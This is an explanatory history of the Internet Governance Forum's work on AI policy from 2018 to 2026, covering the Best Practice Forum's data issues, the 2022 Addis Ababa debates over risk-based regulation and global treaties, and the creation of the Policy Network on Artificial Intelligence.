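On the distribution of risks, contributors suggested that governments could ban certain technologies or uses, as they had banned biological and chemical weapons. They wanted a discussion about banning autonomous weapons, and perhaps also surveillance systems that governments use to repress citizens. This went much further than in 2018, when the group called it "dangerous and unproductive" to write laws about one type of application. The executive summary lists the topic only as "Distribution of risks" and does not mention bans.

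The six data issues were:

- **Quality:** More data are not always better. A face recognition program that has learned only from pictures of white men will have trouble with other faces.
- **Effects of legislation:** Privacy and copyright law can make it harder to check whether a data set is representative.
- **Privacy:** A company can combine several data sets to build a profile of someone without their knowledge.
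- **Ownership:** People could receive a share of the money that companies make from their data.
- **Availability:** A few large companies and populous countries have far more data than others.
- **Sharing:** Some countries keep data within their borders, which limits what others can do with them.

Solving one of these problems may worsen another. For example, to check whether a program treats an ethnic minority fairly, a developer may need personal data that a privacy law restricts. The group identified this conflict but did not propose a way to resolve it. The entries on ownership and availability consist entirely of quotations from one World Economic Forum article, so they are not really the group's own findings.

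### What followed in 2020

The work continued in 2020 under a new name, the Best Practice Forum on Data and New Technologies in an Internet Context. Its subject was now how companies and governments use people's data. Cassa coordinated the group with Emanuela Girardi of the Italian association Pop AI. The group held ten calls between February and October and a session at the online meeting on 12 November.

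The group's main product was an "Issues Card", a list of questions about collecting, storing, using and sharing data. For example, a user can ask how long a company keeps data and who benefits when the company shares it. The card is more practical than most of the 2018 practices, but it does not indicate which answers are acceptable. It is part of the final report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum Data and New Technologies in an Internet Context* (2020).

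At the November session, participants criticised the vocabulary of AI policy. They thought "artificial intelligence" had become a marketing term and suggested talking about algorithms instead. They also objected to "ethical AI", because they thought only people can be ethical. They preferred "digital human rights" to "AI ethics" because UN documents already define human rights.

The case study most closely related to AI came from CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories. By the end of March 2020, 150 volunteers had joined its task force on COVID-19. Almost all its research groups struggled to collect data, partly because of privacy rules and partly because hospitals and governments had no common system for doing so. The problems with privacy rules support the best-practice group's 2019 point about the effects of legislation.

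A new MAG was to choose the groups for 2021. The IGF does not seem to have run a Best Practice Forum on AI in 2021 or 2022, and it set up its Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence only in 2023.

### Did anyone use the reports?

The group wanted its reports to inform policy discussions, technical standards and business decisions. On its first call, it also planned to share results through a network with bodies such as the OECD, the ITU and the IEEE, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum AI, IoT, Big Data* (2018). The 2018 report lists many such bodies, with links to their work, and Nobuhisa Nishigata of the OECD spoke at the Paris session. This shows that the OECD had contact with the group, but not that it used the group's advice.

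The clearest reuse of the reports was within the IGF, where the 2020 group repeated the 2018 advice on narrow definitions and technology-neutral policy and concluded that both were still valid. Outside the group, Digital Watch's *The IGF publishes final output of the Best Practice Forum on AI* summarised the first report, and Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport and Communications publicised the 2019 survey. Neither is evidence that a government, company or UN body based a decision on the reports, though officials may have used them without citing them.

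The group was not well known even at the forum. A participant in the Paris session said that people at other sessions on AI seemed unaware of it. According to an editorial two years later in the Geneva Internet Platform and DiploFoundation's *#IGF2020* (2020), the IGF as a whole "barely registers in the global public space".

The IGF published all three reports, but each carries a disclaimer that the views in it are not necessarily those of the United Nations, so they are best attributed to the group.

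## How did the meetings of 2020 to 2022 lead to a call for an AI policy network?

While the best-practice group was finishing its work, other organisations were turning general statements about AI into laws and standards. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Council of Europe was preparing a treaty. By the end of 2022, participants at the forum had many sets of principles to compare, and some began to ask what the forum could add.

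### How AI became a theme

The IGF set up its first policy networks in 2021. Two were active in 2022, one on internet access and one on internet fragmentation. AI had no network, though it came up often at the yearly meetings. The IGF document that later proposed an AI network lists the subjects discussed in those years, including content moderation on social media, manipulation and disinformation, algorithmic transparency, and human rights.

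AI got its own theme in 2022 mainly because of plans made elsewhere in the UN. The Secretary-General had proposed a Global Digital Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. In February 2022 the MAG agreed to arrange the next programme around the issues in that report, according to the group's own submission on the compact (IGF MAG, 2023). The fifth of the resulting themes was "Addressing Advanced Technologies, including Artificial Intelligence". The theme is therefore weak evidence that participants had become more interested in AI.

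The meeting took place in Addis Ababa and online, and 44% of participants came from Africa. Government representatives made up 29% of participants, a much larger share than in Berlin.

Some of the smaller sessions dealt with AI systems already in use. At a town hall on transparency, the Brazilian computer scientist Nina da Hora said that face recognition in Brazil wrongly matched Black people much more often than others, which had led to unjust detentions. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist who audits AI systems, argued that transparency was meaningless if people could not act on what they learned. Yen-Chia Hsu of the University of Amsterdam had met residents every month while developing a program that assesses air pollution from images, according to the organisers' account in the IGF (2022) session reports. His example supports Birhane's argument. The residents could influence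 the system because its developer wanted their views, but people wrongly detained by the police have no similar way to influence face recognition.

### The main session in Addis Ababa

The 90-minute main session on AI took place on the last morning, 2 December. Thomas Schneider moderated online, with Adam Peake, a MAG member, and Amrita Choudhury in the room. A question on the session page (IGF, 2022) was whether the principles of bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the African Union could lead to a common way of assessing risk. The main conclusions would go into the MAG's submission on the Global Digital Compact.

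Karine Perset of the OECD, who had also spoken in Geneva, could now report on ten principles agreed in 2019. Five are values for AI systems, such as fairness and accountability, and five are recommendations to governments. The OECD had since worked on putting them into practice, partly through an online database of AI policies from 69 countries.

Schneider also spoke as chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI. (The captions in the IGF (2022) transcript attribute this speech to another panellist, Tshilidzi Marwala, but the speaker describes the committee as his own.) He said that existing human rights law already applied to AI, but that the Council had found gaps in how to interpret it. His committee was therefore drafting a binding convention, which countries outside Europe could also help write and join. The committee was also working out the basic elements of an impact assessment,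 which each country could adapt.

Yordanka Ivanova of the European Commission (listed as "Ivanona" in the IGF's records) described the draft AI Act, which took a risk-based approach, with the strictest rules for the uses most likely to harm people. Operators of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and accuracy. The Commission relied heavily on technical standards to specify these requirements.

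Sunil Abraham of Meta preferred lighter rules where the risk was low, and cited an Indian government think tank that had recommended self-regulation or no regulation in such cases. He said Meta had an internal tool for detecting bias and that the company told users why they saw a particular advertisement.

Since Geneva, the discussion had moved from whether to write principles to how to apply them. There was little evidence that the principles had changed anything for people affected by AI. The AI Act and the convention were still drafts. Perset counted policies but did not report their results, and Abraham was describing his own company's tools.

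The most critical speaker was Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, the Latin American digital rights group that had also been on a panel in Geneva. Her organisation had studied how governments in the region used automated systems. Many of these systems did not use machine learning or make fully automated decisions, but they still put people at risk. A law with a strict definition of AI would leave those people unprotected, which is a problem for the best-practice group's 2018 advice to define terms narrowly.

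Venturini also thought the risk-based approach was "insufficient" for the problems of the Global South, because states already had binding human rights obligations that they were not taking into account. Under a risk-based law, a government may be able to use a dangerous system if it meets certain requirements. She wanted the forum to support a moratorium on face recognition in public spaces, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had called for in 2021.

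### The dispute over a global agreement

Sally Radwan Golestan, who coordinated the African Union's working group on AI and had advised the Egyptian government, doubted that states could reach a single binding agreement. She gave three reasons:

- Negotiations would take so long that the text might be out of date before it was finished.
- The result would contain only what nobody objected to.
- A small number of countries, usually Western ones, would dominate.

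She suggested starting with binding agreements within regions, where countries have more similar outlooks. The UN could then help connect the regions, much as engineers build interfaces between systems that use different data formats. Each region would certify AI products in a way that the others could understand, as they do with medical devices. She hoped the regional rules would eventually merge into at most three global standards.

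A participant from Brazil disagreed and compared AI with climate change, where countries had thought it important to agree on an international regime. An associate professor of law at Liverpool, unnamed in the captions, also wanted a treaty, because existing law had gaps. The professor mentioned the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In eight years of talks, states had not agreed on a binding instrument, but they had moved closer on some principles, such as meaningful human control over the use of force.

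That example supports Radwan's position at least as well. Eight years without a treaty is the kind of delay she had warned about, and a principle that all sides can accept may be the watered-down result she expected. But her plan has a weakness that nobody in the session raised. Regions with large markets would probably finish their rules first, and companies elsewhere would have to follow them to sell there. Anthony Wong, president of the International Federation for Information Processing, agreed with Radwan about regional rules and praised European law as "the gold standard" for the world. His praise also suggests how one region could end up setting the rules for others.

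Perset took a middle position. She wanted "interoperability", by which she meant that countries could draw their red lines in different places if they used the same words for the same things. Schneider asked whether, if there was no worldwide law, countries could at least agree on a fact-finding group of experts like the one on climate. President Macron had asked for such a group in Paris four years earlier. None of the panellists answered Schneider's question directly.

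UNESCO's recommendation had the broadest support in the session, though UNESCO had no speaker on the panel. Wong called it the most comprehensive framework he had seen. Venturini said most global debates on AI ethics underrepresented Latin America and Africa, and that the recommendation was the greatest exception. The recommendation is not legally binding, which probably made it easier to agree on.

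### What African participants asked for

Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African who was about to become rector of the United Nations University, asked for changes to data, education and lawmaking. He said that some AI systems failed to recognise African faces because developers had far less data on Africans. Most models were also designed for nearly complete data, whereas much of Africa's data is missing. A health system designed this way may work badly there even if its developers have removed other biases.

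He wanted everyone to learn about AI and mentioned a university in Johannesburg that had made a course compulsory for its 50,000 students. He also wanted members of parliament to be trained so they could write laws and form national plans. Like Radwan, he favoured regional work, in his case through the Southern African Development Community, because single countries lacked the scale.

Marwala, the Brazilian participant and the lawyer from Liverpool all thought "bias" was too weak a word. The Brazilian preferred to talk about structural inequality within and between countries. The lawyer said policies should name the groups AI harms.

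An Ethiopian-born participant living in Australia and New Zealand asked what plan the UN and the IGF had for managing big data and for the jobs lost to self-service checkouts. Schneider replied, accurately, that the forum was for dialogue and did not make action plans. The participant had asked the same question the day before and had not received a convincing answer then either.

Representation was a problem outside the AI sessions too. The organisers of a workshop on African voices in digital policy concluded that these voices were not heard globally "as much as they should" be. They cited a DiploFoundation study that found few Africans chairing committees in the Geneva bodies that set technical standards. This matters for AI because, as Ivanova explained, the EU intended to use standards to implement its law.

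### Severe risks

Participants again spent little time on severe risks. In the main session, autonomous weapons came up only in the argument about treaties. A participant from an African organisation said that AI must remain accountable to people and that "under no circumstances should it be let loose". Nobody discussed how an AI system might escape human control or how people could prevent this. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two days earlier, but it does not appear in the captions.

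Unlike the Geneva Messages, the Addis Ababa Messages mention human control of AI. They call it "essential" to prevent algorithms from causing "undesired or uncontrolled" outcomes, and they acknowledge that AI can endanger human safety. They do not mention autonomous weapons or suggest how to keep control.

### From a remark to a draft Message

The idea of a network developed during the second half of the main session. An audience member listed the work of UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the UN, and asked what role the IGF could have alongside them. Peake suggested that the forum might review principles every year. Schneider later expanded this into a proposal to spend half a day or a day at each annual meeting on how far organisations had got in applying their principles and assessing risks.

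Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government then went further and proposed a policy network on AI. It could study interoperability and ways to avoid discrimination against people from the Global South. He also wanted to connect AI with data governance, because he thought citizens and societies should control their data. He chose the IGF because it brought together the knowledge of all stakeholder groups and belonged to the UN while remaining open to everyone. He said the IGF would probably decide on its networks in January, so the community should come forward with proposals.

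Schneider was also a Swiss official, as EuroDIG's *How to put ‘Katowice IGF Messages’ into practice?* (2022) shows, but he moderated as chair of the Council of Europe's committee. He welcomed Cancio's proposal and included it in his summary with the yearly review. Perset liked the idea of a review but said that it would need tools and metrics, and that people had trouble finding existing ones.

Radwan objected to part of the plan, saying the IGF should not review implementation "because there are many fora discussing implementation". She preferred a survey, once or twice a year, of the tools and metrics available for applying the principles. Schneider thanked her and called on the next speaker, so she got no direct reply.

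Venturini said that differences in power kept some people from taking part in so many separate processes, and that the IGF could bring the discussions together. Ivanova said afterwards that an exchange of good practice could include civil society and others outside international organisations. These are good reasons for an open meeting place, but they don't show that the IGF itself needed to review implementation.

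The secretariat's draft Messages suggested using the IGF as "a platform for developing cooperation mechanisms on artificial intelligence" and considering a policy network "to review the implementation of different principles with appropriate tools and metrics". The draft combined Cancio's network, Schneider's review and Perset's metrics, and kept the task that Radwan had advised against.

Neither sentence is in the final Messages, which the IGF (2022) published after the public consultation. The document proposing the network quotes both sentences and paraphrases other points, apparently also from the draft. The final Messages differ from these quotations and paraphrases in several ways.

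| Subject | Draft, as given in the proposal | Final Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Future work | The IGF as a platform, and a possible policy network | Not included |
| Who should help set global standards | The Global South, with regional initiatives | All countries, "including developing and developed countries", with regional initiatives |
| Whom technology can harm | Gender and sexual minorities, people with disabilities and other marginalised communities | "Vulnerable and marginalised groups" in particular |
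| Missing data | Analysts should take it into account | Not included |

Two of these changes go against requests from the main session, since Marwala had raised missing data and the lawyer from Liverpool had asked for the victims of AI to be named. The final text also includes Radwan's view that global agreement "cannot be achieved in one straightforward process", although at least two participants had argued against it or for a more ambitious approach.

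The two sentences may have been removed without anyone opposing the network. The Messages were meant as a contribution to the Global Digital Compact, and an editor may have thought that a plan for the forum's own work did not belong there. The IGF's web page for the network, *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI)*, attributes both sentences to the Messages without mentioning that they come from the draft, whereas the proposal correctly cites the draft.

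### The written proposal and the invitation

The proposal to the MAG covered 2023 and 2024. It refers to "proposing organizations" but does not name them, so Cancio is the only identifiable proposer. The network was meant to become an "institutional home" for research, debate and recommendations on AI policy.

The proposal acknowledged that there was already "a plethora of AI governance frameworks", most of them from the Global North and in English or other "latinate" languages. The network would sort through them, draw attention to work from the rest of the world, and collect the community's advice for the Global Digital Compact. This answers the objection that other bodies were already doing the work, and it is a better answer than anyone gave Radwan in the session. To make this credible, the proposal asked for reserved places for people from the Global South, financial help for them to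 attend, and room for them to put issues on the agenda.

The planned work included a report for the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, a document on ethical practices and a series of webinars. In 2024 the network would develop "shared principles on AI governance" and recommend how to apply them. These would add to the "enormous amount" of existing principles that Schneider had spoken of at an earlier session. The plan did not include the yearly review of implementation or Radwan's survey of tools. The web page lists the report, the document and the webinars, but not the shared principles.

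The MAG must have approved the network by 22 March 2023, when the secretariat invited the IGF community to join its mailing list. Moreira (2023) forwarded the email to a coalition on internet rights as *Invitation to Join the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence!* The special focus for 2023 was AI and "related aspects of data governance", the connection Cancio had asked for. In June, members met to form drafting teams for the three chapters of the first report, according to the IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Meeting II Summary Report* (2023).

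### The network since 2023

The 2023 report covered the interoperability of AI rules, race and gender, and the environment, and the 2024 policy brief added liability and labour. At the forum's June 2025 meeting, a participant asked how to avoid fragmentation among UN bodies, and Mario Nobile of Italy's digital agency suggested that the network keep a repository of research and good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025). That August, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which made the network's role less clear. In April 2026 Orbicom (2026), a network of UNESCO chairs in communication, proposed to the Global Dialogue a knowledge-sharing platform similar to Nobile's repository, to be run under the UN.
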